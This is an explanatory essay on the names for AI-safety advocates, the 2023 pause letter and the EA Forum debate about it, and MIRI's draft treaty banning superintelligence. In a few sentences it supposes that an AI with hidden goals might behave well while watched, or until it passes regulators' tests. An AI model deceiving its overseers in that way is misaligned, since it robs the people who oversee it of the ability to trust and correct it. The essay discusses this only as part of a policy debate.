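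Hostile writers therefore use the word to make different charges. The essay on OpenAI accuses safetyists of panic, the newsletter's reader accuses them of wanting central control, and Ball accuses them of bad logic. Another online commenter, writing after the OpenAI crisis, portrayed them as a semi-secret network that used charities to gain a foothold in established institutions. Only the charge of panic closely resembles the original complaint about safetyism, since someone who reasons badly or wants too much government may still be willing to make trade-offs.

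Some people inside the movement do see a refusal to make trade-offs. One effective altruist who opposes slowing AI complained that support for a slowdown had become a "sacred" value that united much of the movement more strongly than its other principles did. That is very close to Haidt and Lukianoff's definition. But Nate Soares, who is among the most alarmed people in the field, has described a very large risk as a sign of progress, which fits the definition badly. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe* (2022), he says he thinks developers who could deploy a powerful AGI with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people would probably have solved most of the alignment problem already, and could then make disaster much less likely.

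### The gap that the word fills

Soares also disliked the word "safe". He pointed out that people can already build AI systems that will not destroy the world, because those systems are too weak to do so. The hard part is building one that is both safe and powerful enough to matter. Others in the field had the more practical problem that "AI safety" named a subject, but there was no convenient noun for the people who cared about it.

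In December 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander appealed to two groups to stop quarrelling. He described one group as wanting AI to be less racist today, and the other as hoping "to not be killed by murderbots" a couple of decades later. When Häggström retold this appeal in 2024, he called them "AI ethicists and AI safetyists".

None of the existing alternatives to "safetyist" covers quite the same people. "AI safety researcher" leaves out campaigners, donors and politicians. "Effective altruist" includes people who donate only to malaria charities and have no interest in AI. It also leaves out people who fear AI but never joined the movement. "Safety advocate" works reasonably well, and Leicht uses it often, but it fits someone who lobbies for safety better than someone who only studies it.

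Meanwhile, the field's name was changing. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes its author's 2021 doctoral thesis, according to which "AI alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" as the usual term for technical work on existential risk. A researcher later told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier.

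"Safety" had also come to cover much more than extinction. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* reported in March 2024 that some people in the industry worried about companies using the word for guardrails against bias and other politically charged problems. Yudkowsky told Semafor that people needed separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure that banks' AI systems lend fairly. Some specialists in engineering safety object that the word originally concerned accidents in engineered systems, and that applying it to either social injustice or human extinction stretches it.

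Yudkowsky led an attempt to replace "AI safety" with "AI notkilleveryoneism". The new name makes clear that the goal is to stop AI from killing everyone, not to set policy on matters such as bank loans. People who use it commit to that goal without taking a position on how likely disaster is. But it is long and sounds like a joke, which is awkward for people who want governments to take them seriously, and the noun for a person, "notkilleveryoneist", is even clumsier. The name never caught on widely, and critics of the movement continued to say "doomer".

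### The quarrel over "doomer"

"Doomer" covers at least three beliefs about extinction from AI:

- It is likely enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it.
- It will probably happen, though people should still try to stop it.
- It is inevitable, and trying to stop it is pointless.

The heads of the leading AI companies accepted something like the first belief when they signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Yudkowsky holds the second. Hardly anyone worried about AI holds the third, although it is a common meaning of "doomer" in arguments about climate change. The label can therefore suggest that people have given up when they are in fact campaigning because they think disaster can be prevented.

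"Doomer" also conflates a forecast with a policy. The word seems to fit someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent better than someone who puts it at 5 percent, but the more pessimistic person may still want American companies to continue, and the less pessimistic one may want a ban.

Another objection came from a LessWrong writer who asked people to avoid the word "doomer". The writer cited the essayist Paul Graham's claim that people cannot have a fruitful argument about something that has become part of their identity. A belief about AI risk ought to change with the evidence, but someone who is called a doomer and has doomer friends has social reasons not to change it. The writer also complained that outsiders had chosen the name and that it recalls "OK boomer", a phrase young people use to dismiss their elders. The writer had assumed that a doomer was someone who put the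 chance of catastrophe above about 80 percent, but a few people the writer asked at a party understood the word differently.

The post suggested "AI pessimist" for those who expect a bad outcome and "AI concerned" for those who think one likely enough to worry about. It preferred longer descriptions where possible, on the theory that if naming people takes more effort, writers may discuss the arguments instead. Rob Bensinger of MIRI offered a more exact scale:

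- **AGI risk fractionalist:** puts the chance of doom below 2 percent
- **AGI-wary:** around 2 to 20 percent
- **AGI-alarmed:** around 20 to 80 percent
- **AGI-grim:** above 80 percent

These terms separate the forecast from the policy, but they require people to state a number, and most people have never chosen one.

One commenter on the LessWrong post was unpersuaded, arguing that the movement was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a major political programme, so other people were bound to talk about it and needed a name for it. The commenter said that members objected to "AI safety" because it now meant a different group with different aims, and to "doomer" because it was rude. The commenter chose "doomer", preferring rudeness to inaccuracy, but promised to switch as soon as the movement adopted a name for itself. The commenter thought "AI pessimist" might work, although other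 groups could take it over as they had taken over "AI safety".

The complaint about the lack of a name is fair, but it does not make "doomer" accurate. Critics can say "people who want to ban superintelligence" when they mean that. The phrase is longer, but readers learn from it what the dispute is about.

"Safetyist" avoids some of these problems. It names a priority, so it can apply to someone who puts the risk at 5 percent or 95 percent, and it does not suggest despair. However, it is still unclear what "safety" covers. The term also sorts people into camps just as "doomer" does, so Graham's warning about identity applies to it too. People who know the campus debate may also hear an insult that the speaker did not intend.

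Of these labels, "decel", short for "decelerationist", refers most directly to policy. Quillette's *To Accelerate or Decelerate AI* (2023) used the "accel/decel" split to explain the power struggle at OpenAI. This simple division leaves out anyone who wants both faster progress in medical AI and a halt to superintelligence.

| Label | Who uses it | Whether the people it describes accept it | What it implies about policy |
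|---|---|---|---|
| **Safetyist** | Sympathetic writers, political commentators and some journalists; also hostile critics | Some do, while others hear "safetyism" and refuse it | Some priority for safety; a halt only if the speaker adds one |
| **Doomer** | Mostly critics, and journalists reporting the dispute | Mostly not | Often taken to mean support for a halt, though it describes a forecast |
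| **Decel** | Mostly accelerationists | Rarely, since it is usually an insult | Slower development |
| **Effective altruist** | Members, critics and journalists | Members do, but many people worried about AI are not members | Nothing definite; members disagree about slowing AI |
| **AI safety advocate** | Commentators and many people in the movement | Generally, though Yudkowsky wants a narrower name than "AI safety" | Anything from better testing to a ban |
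| **AI notkilleveryoneist** | Yudkowsky and some of his allies | A few do | Preventing extinction, by whatever means |

In its neutral sense, "safetyist" covers people who support very different policies. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that regulation was not enough and called for an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". Häggström's sense of the word fits both Krueger and Amodei, who favours pacing and whose company does the work Krueger wants to halt.

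## The 2023 pause letter and the debate among effective altruists

People worried about AI had disagreed about a halt before Krueger and Amodei did. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* brought the idea to wide public attention in March 2023. Six months later, a group of effective altruists and others who feared AI debated whether they wanted a pause, and found that they also disagreed about what "pause" meant.

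### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute wanted a pause of at least six months that would start immediately, be public and verifiable, and include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would audit the results. Developers would also work with governments to create new regulators, track large pools of computing power and establish liability for harm that AI causes. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute admitted that this work would take longer than six months, but it hoped a pause would help build the political will. It also believed that the companies would like to pause but kept going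 because of competition.

The letter raised both present and future dangers. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over all jobs, and whether they should build minds that might one day replace humans. It quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now."

The institute argued that scientists had paused research before, citing human cloning and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where researchers who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. Biologists soon went back to recombinant DNA work, but bans on human cloning are still in force. A reader could therefore take the letter as a request for a short pause or as the start of a much longer one.

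### Who signed and what followed

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. On the same day, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The total eventually passed 31,000.

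The early list of signatories was unreliable. Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and some people maliciously added other people's names. The institute then tightened its checks. It also acknowledged that some real signatories did not fully agree with the text.

The leading companies did not pause. That week, however, the Center for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI. The institute saw both calls as part of the same momentum, though the timing alone does not show that the letter caused either.

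The American public was more receptive than the companies. In the week after the letter, the polling company YouGov found that 58 to 61 percent of American adults supported a pause, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51 percent support.

### The objection from researchers on present harms

Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers who also distrusted the companies. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay about the resulting quarrel, cites a TechCrunch headline of 31 March in which AI ethicists complained that the letter "ignores the actual harms". Many of them had struggled for years to get attention or funding for their own warnings, while newspapers around the world were now covering a letter about hypothetical future minds.

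They also thought such talk helped the companies. A warning that a product may soon outsmart humanity also advertises its power, and can attract investors and recruits. The linguist Emily Bender argued, less charitably, that extinction worries elites because they are unlikely to suffer harm from AI unless everyone else does first.

The two sides relied on some of the same research. The letter's first footnote, on the risks of AI, cites a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues about the dangers of large language models. The Future of Life Institute replied that it shared the ethicists' concerns and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons.

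That reply answers the charge of indifference but not a narrower objection. The proposed pause covered only systems stronger than GPT-4, so an employer with biased hiring software could have gone on using it. In the later debate among effective altruists, a commenter made a similar point against people who cited current harms to argue for a pause. Holly Elmore, who campaigned for a pause, answered that it would at least keep existing harms from getting worse. This is plausible for job losses, which may grow as models improve, but less so for a flawed hiring program that is already on sale.

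### Five positions on a pause

Some people in the AI safety community had begun to argue for slowing AI shortly before the letter. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) observed that people who feared someone would build a machine that would annihilate humanity often planned to build a safer one first. Grace thought they should at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building the dangerous one. *The AGI Awakeness valley of doom*, a later post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, says that slowing AI has become far more popular in the community since Grace's essay.

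In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on the forum about pausing AI. According to Scott Alexander's summary the following month, *Pause For Thought* (2023), everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. Yet the organisers could find nobody to defend the six-month pause proposed in the letter, which many participants had signed. Alexander concluded that the six-month pause was a compromise nobody really supported, and that people had signed the letter to show support for one of the stronger or more exact proposals behind it.

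He sorted the participants' views into five positions:

| Position | When the pause starts | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple pause** | Now | After a fixed period, such as six months |
| **Surgical pause** | Just before developers can build a dangerous system | Before less careful rivals catch up |
| **Regulatory pause** | As soon as governments can arrange it | When regulators are ready to judge new models |
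| **Total stop** | Now | Perhaps decades later, when people know how to build AI safely or can no longer enforce the stop |
| **No pause** | Never | Not applicable |

Most participants thought a simple pause would be useless, because the companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway. It could also do harm, because the companies that cared most about safety were the most likely to obey and would lose ground to the others.

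#### The surgical pause

An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory proposed a conditional pause, which Alexander groups with surgical pauses. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto other computers and surviving there without help. If a model could do, for example, 80 percent of the necessary subtasks with 80 percent reliability, its developer would have to stop until it could show that the risk would not arise.

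The researcher's best argument was that safety research improves when researchers can study more powerful models, so a month of pause is more useful later than now. More people would also support a later pause, because few disagree that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

A pause would be hard to time. Alexander gives the example of a West on the verge of dangerous AI with China two years behind, in which case the ideal pause would last just under two years. In practice, nobody would know exactly how close the West was to dangerous AI or how far behind China was. Elmore adds that stopping at the last safe moment leaves no margin, because if anyone broke the pause, the next step might be superintelligence.

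#### The regulatory pause

In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim argued that governments should build the institutions needed for a pause before starting one. He thought an immediate pause would fail because nobody could monitor it, and that a company or country that stopped alone would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. He called on every country to immediately pass a law, taking effect in 2025, that would prohibit training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed and approved it. Safety experts would relax the rules as they became confident that particular kinds of system were safe.

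Manheim compared AI to a basement fire that has not yet reached the people in the attic. People who disagree about its size can still agree to install sprinklers, and if they wait until everyone is convinced, it will be too late.

Alexander defends regulation more backhandedly, arguing that regulators usually fail by preventing too much. One of his examples is American medicines, which are mostly safe and fairly effective. But approval costs so much that few new ones appear, and by his account the delays kill hundreds of thousands of people. Such caution is worthwhile if AI might destroy the world, but not if the worst it can do is send more spam. But it works only if regulators can recognise a dangerous system, and a superintelligence might behave well until it had passed their tests.

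#### The total stop

Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted that such tests could be enough. He thought people were "radically unprepared on a technical level" for AI smarter than themselves and would have very little time to learn once it existed. He therefore wanted a long pause on large training runs.

Alexander thinks a total stop could last a few decades at most. Governments can monitor supercomputers fairly easily, but chips and training methods keep improving, so someone might eventually train a dangerous system on a laptop. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or abandon the stop. He guessed that drastic limits on computing might delay advanced AI from about 2040 to 2070.

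#### No pause

Nora Belrose opposed any pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she argued that researchers make AI safe by testing a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. A pause would force them to practise on GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought they could already align "pretty well". She treated the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a natural experiment. Researchers then had no general-purpose model to study, and she considered their theories mostly useless or misleading.

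She also expected a pause to cover only some countries. Reckless researchers would move to countries without a pause or rent computers there, and the countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that had not. She thought even a worldwide pause would be a mistake, because a government strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

Other participants disputed her evidence. Daniel Filan thought some of the early theoretical work had anticipated modern research. Several thought that good behaviour by a chatbot proves little, since a system with hidden goals would also behave well while people had power over it. Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers whether they needed better models, and they said they still had plenty to do with GPT-4. The sample is tiny, but it is evidence against the claim that a short pause would leave them with nothing useful to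 do. The Hugging Face break-in has since weakened the case for Belrose's optimism, although it involved systems much more capable than GPT-4.

Two other opponents, Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope, had narrower worries. Barnett feared a temporary pause would become permanent, and was more open to a licensing system. Pope thought the biggest danger was that AI would concentrate power, so he opposed rules that would leave the technology to a few supposedly safer companies.

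### The overhang argument

Belrose's most influential argument was about overhang, the unused potential that builds up if governments stop developers from training better models while chips and algorithms keep improving. When the pause ends, developers can use this potential all at once.

Suppose governments impose a two-year ban on training models more capable than GPT-4, and a developer's training budget stays the same. Belrose assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021, which means it would grow by a factor of 2^(1/2.5), or about 1.32, each year.

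Algorithms improve faster. Barnett cited an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halves roughly every nine months. The estimate is very uncertain and may not hold for language models, but it implies that algorithms become about 2.52 times as efficient each year (2^(12/9)).

The two gains multiply, because a better algorithm gets more out of every calculation and a better chip performs more calculations for the same money:

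- One year: 1.32 × 2.52 ≈ 3.3
- Two years: 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 11

When the ban ends, the developer can carry out a training run about 11 times as effective as the last one it was allowed, for the same price. If it had also saved enough to spend four times as much, the run would be about 44 times as effective.

Without the ban, the developer would have reached the same 11-fold gain on the same date, but it would probably have built at least one model in between. Belrose thinks those intermediate models matter a great deal because when each system is only modestly stronger than the last, people can find its faults before they build the next one, and can use older, well-tested systems to help them. She believes nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps.

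The size of the jump depends partly on how governments write the rule. Under a compute threshold, developers could still use better algorithms in smaller training runs, so the strongest legal model would keep improving. The unused gain would come mainly from chips, and it would be only about 1.7 times over two years. A compute threshold would therefore leave a smaller overhang than a limit on capability, but it would also do less to stop progress.

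Moreover, an 11-fold gain in effective computation would make a model less than 11 times as capable, because returns to computation diminish sharply. Belrose cites these diminishing returns to argue that AI will advance gradually if nobody interferes, but they would also make the jump in capability after a pause smaller.

A writer in City Journal, a conservative magazine, also opposed a pause, but used the similar phrase "capability overhang" to mean abilities of existing models that nobody has yet learned to use. On that view, a pause would not prevent social disruption, because users would go on discovering what GPT-4 could do. But this kind of overhang does not suggest a sudden jump when training resumes. If anything, a pause would give users and regulators more time to adapt before the next model arrived.

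### The replies

Governments could lift a pause gradually. Elmore favoured scheduled increases in the computation allowed for training, which the researcher Jaime Sevilla has called a "moving bright line". She also suggested controlling the production of chips, so that less hardware would pile up.

Belrose answered that a gradual end only partly solves the problem. In the example of a two-year ban, if governments then let developers catch up over four years, developers would go through six years of progress in four, and effective computation would grow about sixfold each year instead of 3.3-fold. Growth would return to its usual rate immediately only if a permanent limit kept developers two years behind. Belrose also doubted that politicians would keep to a careful timetable. Another participant, Zach Stein-Perlman, feared that the United States might see China catching up and abandon a pause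 early, with the whole overhang still in place.

Some supporters of a pause accepted the risk of an overhang. *We're not ready*, another post on the EA Forum, favours an American moratorium even if it did not slow progress in hardware or algorithms, because it would show other countries that the United States took the threat seriously. Its author has "very low confidence" in this view. If other governments did not respond, the United States would face an overhang without having gained their cooperation.

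Others have tried to design a slowdown that avoids this problem. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends moving slowly through the levels of capability at which extra time would reduce risk the most, with controls that governments can adjust as evidence comes in. If that worked, developers would still build the intermediate models that Belrose wants, but with more time between them. Amodei later called a similar approach pacing.

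The overhang argument is therefore strong against a short, fixed pause that ends all at once. It is much weaker against a slowdown, and it barely applies to a stop that lasts until people know how to build AI safely, though such a stop would be far harder to enforce. The argument also does not show that the harm from a jump in capabilities would outweigh the benefit of two extra years of research. Participants disagreed about that mainly because they disagreed about how much researchers could learn from existing models.

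### Whether to take the case to the public

Elmore wanted a global pause on frontier models until they could be made safe, and she wanted the public to demand it. Under a pause, companies would have to prove that their systems were safe, instead of critics having to prove that they were dangerous. Safety advocates had mostly tried to persuade companies and officials in private. Elmore thought they should also protest, as animal welfare groups do, because companies negotiate more willingly with moderates when radicals are also pressuring them.

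Elmore thought even clumsy rules might help. American agencies take an average of 3.4 years to complete an environmental assessment, a delay that people usually consider a drawback. If AI might become catastrophic in five years, she wrote, a few extra years would be "a godsend". She helped organise a protest at Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, jacobjacob describes it as a protest against "irreversible proliferation", a reference to Meta's practice of publishing its models' weights.

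The anonymous researcher thought public pressure would backfire. They argued that much of the best safety work is technical and hard to explain, so companies under pressure would spend their effort on whatever looked good to voters, and might even replace safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. The researcher also expected campaigners to demand an unconditional pause, because a conditional one is hard to explain on a placard. They conceded that public pressure would get more done, and called this "a huge advantage".

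Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI but stressed that he was speaking for himself, worried about how campaigning would affect the safety community. He described two possible futures. In one, AI safety becomes the place where the brightest young researchers go to talk about how the models work, much like the early computer hacking scene. They do excellent research, and when the public demands regulation, there are plenty of competent people to staff the new institutions.

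In the other scenario, AI safety comes to resemble the environmental movement as Ngo sees it, with wide support but few allies among the experts it needs. Members treat AI progress as a sin and think anyone who is not depressed is not serious enough. Environmentalists have often blocked nuclear power, which could have helped against climate change. Safety campaigners might similarly obstruct the work most likely to make AI safe by making advanced models very hard for researchers to study.

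Ngo said he had exaggerated both futures, and he thought public campaigns for strong rules could be valuable. His evidence for the second future was anecdotal. Someone had called a friend of his, a machine learning researcher, "worse than Hitler", and some people hesitated to pay for ChatGPT because they felt it would contribute to the problem. These stories show that the attitude existed, but not how common it was or whether campaigns for a pause had caused it.

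He also blamed the change on people who thought technical progress on alignment was hopeless. A commenter replied that many had come to expect powerful AI sooner. Someone who thinks powerful AI is fifteen years away may see a pause now as useless, but someone who expects it in five may see no other way to finish alignment research in time. The commenter guessed that environmentalism had taken at least five years to develop the faults Ngo described, and hoped that AI safety would not have time to develop them.

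### A split among safetyists

After the debate, Manheim concluded that most participants wanted the same outcome but disagreed about what would happen. Optimists about alignment generally opposed a pause, while most pessimists seemed willing to accept evidence that a particular system was safe. He hoped more evidence would bring the two sides together.

The anonymous researcher thought that optimism should matter less than whether a pause improves the odds, and that a pessimist who expects a pause to end in a sudden jump has as much reason to oppose it as an optimist does. A commenter in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, a thread of her short posts, gave a less flattering explanation of why some people who had wanted regulation lost their enthusiasm. They could imagine governments regulating perfectly while regulation was a distant possibility, but once it became likely, they remembered how governments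 had handled Covid-19.

Outsiders might call both Belrose and Elmore safetyists, since both wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe, but Elmore was organising protests for a pause that Belrose thought would make catastrophe more likely. Alexander's position was somewhere between theirs. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent, but he thought that without AI there was a better than even chance that civilisation would collapse or badly decline within a century. He was therefore willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause, but did not want a permanent one.

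## Proposals for an international ban on superintelligence

Since the 2023 debate, supporters of a long halt have specified more precisely what they want governments to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, the shortest of the main proposals, is a single sentence. PauseAI has a brief plan for a treaty among all members of the United Nations. By far the most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It includes a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each.

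| | *Statement on Superintelligence* | PauseAI's proposal (October 2024) | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it forbids** | Developing superintelligence | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4, unless its safety can be guaranteed | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, research that advances toward superintelligence, and large unmonitored groups of AI chips |
| **What stays legal** | Any AI short of superintelligence | Narrow AI, such as software that finds cancer in scans, and weaker general models | Running existing models, small training runs, larger ones with approval, and research on specific applications |
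| **Who enforces it** | Not specified | A new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency | A coalition led by the United States and China |
| **What would end it** | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Knowing how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control | Agreement between the leading members that the danger has passed |

### Where the short proposals leave room for dispute

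The *Statement* names no regulator, penalty or training limit, and people describe its target differently. The text refers to AI that outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's own announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), refers to "most" cognitive tasks, a standard that developers would reach sooner. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) describes a technology that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, which developers might reach later. A government that turned the *Statement* into law would have to choose a threshold.

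Signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Who is right depends on whether anyone could meet the conditions. Companies must prove that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and nobody calls that a ban because many medicines pass. If nobody could ever show that superintelligence was safe, the same kind of rule would forbid it permanently.

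PauseAI's more specific plan would cover any general model with more than 10¹² parameters (roughly, its weights), more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or abilities that its developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. The agency would have to approve large training runs before they start and new models before their release. A February 2025 version of the proposal opens by asking for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems", which avoids tying the demand to an ageing model. However, PauseAI accepts in the 2024 text that alignment may be impossible, in which case it would never allow the training to resume.

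### The training limits

MIRI's draft divides training runs by the number of calculations they use:

- **Below 10²² FLOP:** anyone may train a model without permission.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer must submit its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** training is illegal, though the coalition's technical staff may make exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

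The upper limit is a tenth of PauseAI's, and developers had already passed it when the draft appeared. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms would make each permitted run more capable. They compare the limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the great powers scrap warships they had already built. They also say all their numbers are guesses that negotiators should revise.

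### Registering the chips

Governments can enforce a limit on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and register it. The register would list each cluster's location and the type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of its chips, and governments would update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them remotely, as customers of cloud computing companies already do. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists.

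Inspectors would track new chips from the factory. The small number of companies that can make them would make this easier. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training limits. Someone with exactly 16 would not have to register them, so the question is how long they would need for an illegal training run. An H100 can perform 989 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at the cruder 8-bit precision, which Scher and colleagues assume a cheat would use. They also assume that the chips achieve half their theoretical speed:

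- One chip: 989 × 10¹² × 2 × 0.5 = 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second
- Sixteen chips: 16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 2 years

The same cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. People could therefore secretly do small runs that require approval, but a forbidden run would be impractically slow.

### Cheating

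A cheat with more chips would need much less time. The draft's appendix estimates how quickly governments could register clusters of each size:

| Size of hidden cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments could have registered clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |

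For most cluster sizes, governments would find the chips just before their owners could break the limit. But countries would promise under the treaty to register everything within 120 days, and according to the table, finding the smallest clusters might take until the second year.

Chips that are already missing are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A single training run slightly above the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would not be a disaster, since models of that size already exist, but a secret project lasting months would be more serious. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, roughly 300 times the limit.

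The main reply is that large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much power as a small city, along with transmission lines that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, their plan relies more on sales records, police stings and informants. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum.

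Inspectors at a declared site would have to tell whether its chips were training a new model or running an old one. With 2025 methods, chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so connecting them with slow cables would let a company run its chatbot but not train a successor. Inspectors could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the chips would have to stay switched off.

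The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections of suspected secret sites a year in each country, which would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But each inspection needs the agreement of every member of the coalition's Executive Council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries keep spying on each other and forbidding them to interfere with each other's satellites. A veto would also look like an admission of guilt, though the other country would not learn from it what was happening at the site.

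The treaty lets people keep using existing models, and that provision now looks harder to defend. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought those models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer by doing research themselves. They warned governments not to wait for a model that was, because governments would then have to police how people use AI as well as how they train it, which is more intrusive. They make the same argument to supporters of a surgical pause. In a podcast essay for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A company's account of its own progress is weak evidence, but if the claim is even roughly right, a treaty signed today would need limits on use that the 2025 draft leaves out.

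### Better algorithms and the ban on research

A limit on computation becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Rodriguez compares it to limiting a car's fuel, which works only until engineers build a more efficient engine. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. For the largest unregistered cluster, the time needed to match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would shrink accordingly:

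- After one year: 731 ÷ 3 ≈ 244 days
- After two years: 731 ÷ 9 ≈ 81 days
- After four years: 731 ÷ 81 ≈ 9 days

Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

Governments could keep lowering the limits, as an earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed. Eventually, though, the limits would apply to home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to stop the algorithms from improving. PauseAI also proposes limiting the publication of new training methods, and perhaps progress in computer hardware.

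The draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across many small, scattered clusters, and on faster AI chips. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited parts of this research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, would remain legal. Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules and punish people who broke them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some former AI laboratories.

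Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because frontier AI depends on so few people. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. As precedents, they cite American law, which has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, and an international centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. But nuclear secrecy began when few people knew how to build a bomb, whereas millions already have basic technical knowledge of AI and much of the research is public.

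The draft's commentary concedes that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI unnoticed. The ban would be more effective against the steady improvements that come from large, well-funded laboratories. Even partial success would give inspectors more time, though it would not make the treaty safe indefinitely. If algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of 3, the cluster in the example would still need almost five months after four years, rather than nine days.

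### When a state refuses

A country that suspected another member of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Countries that did not join generally could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join.

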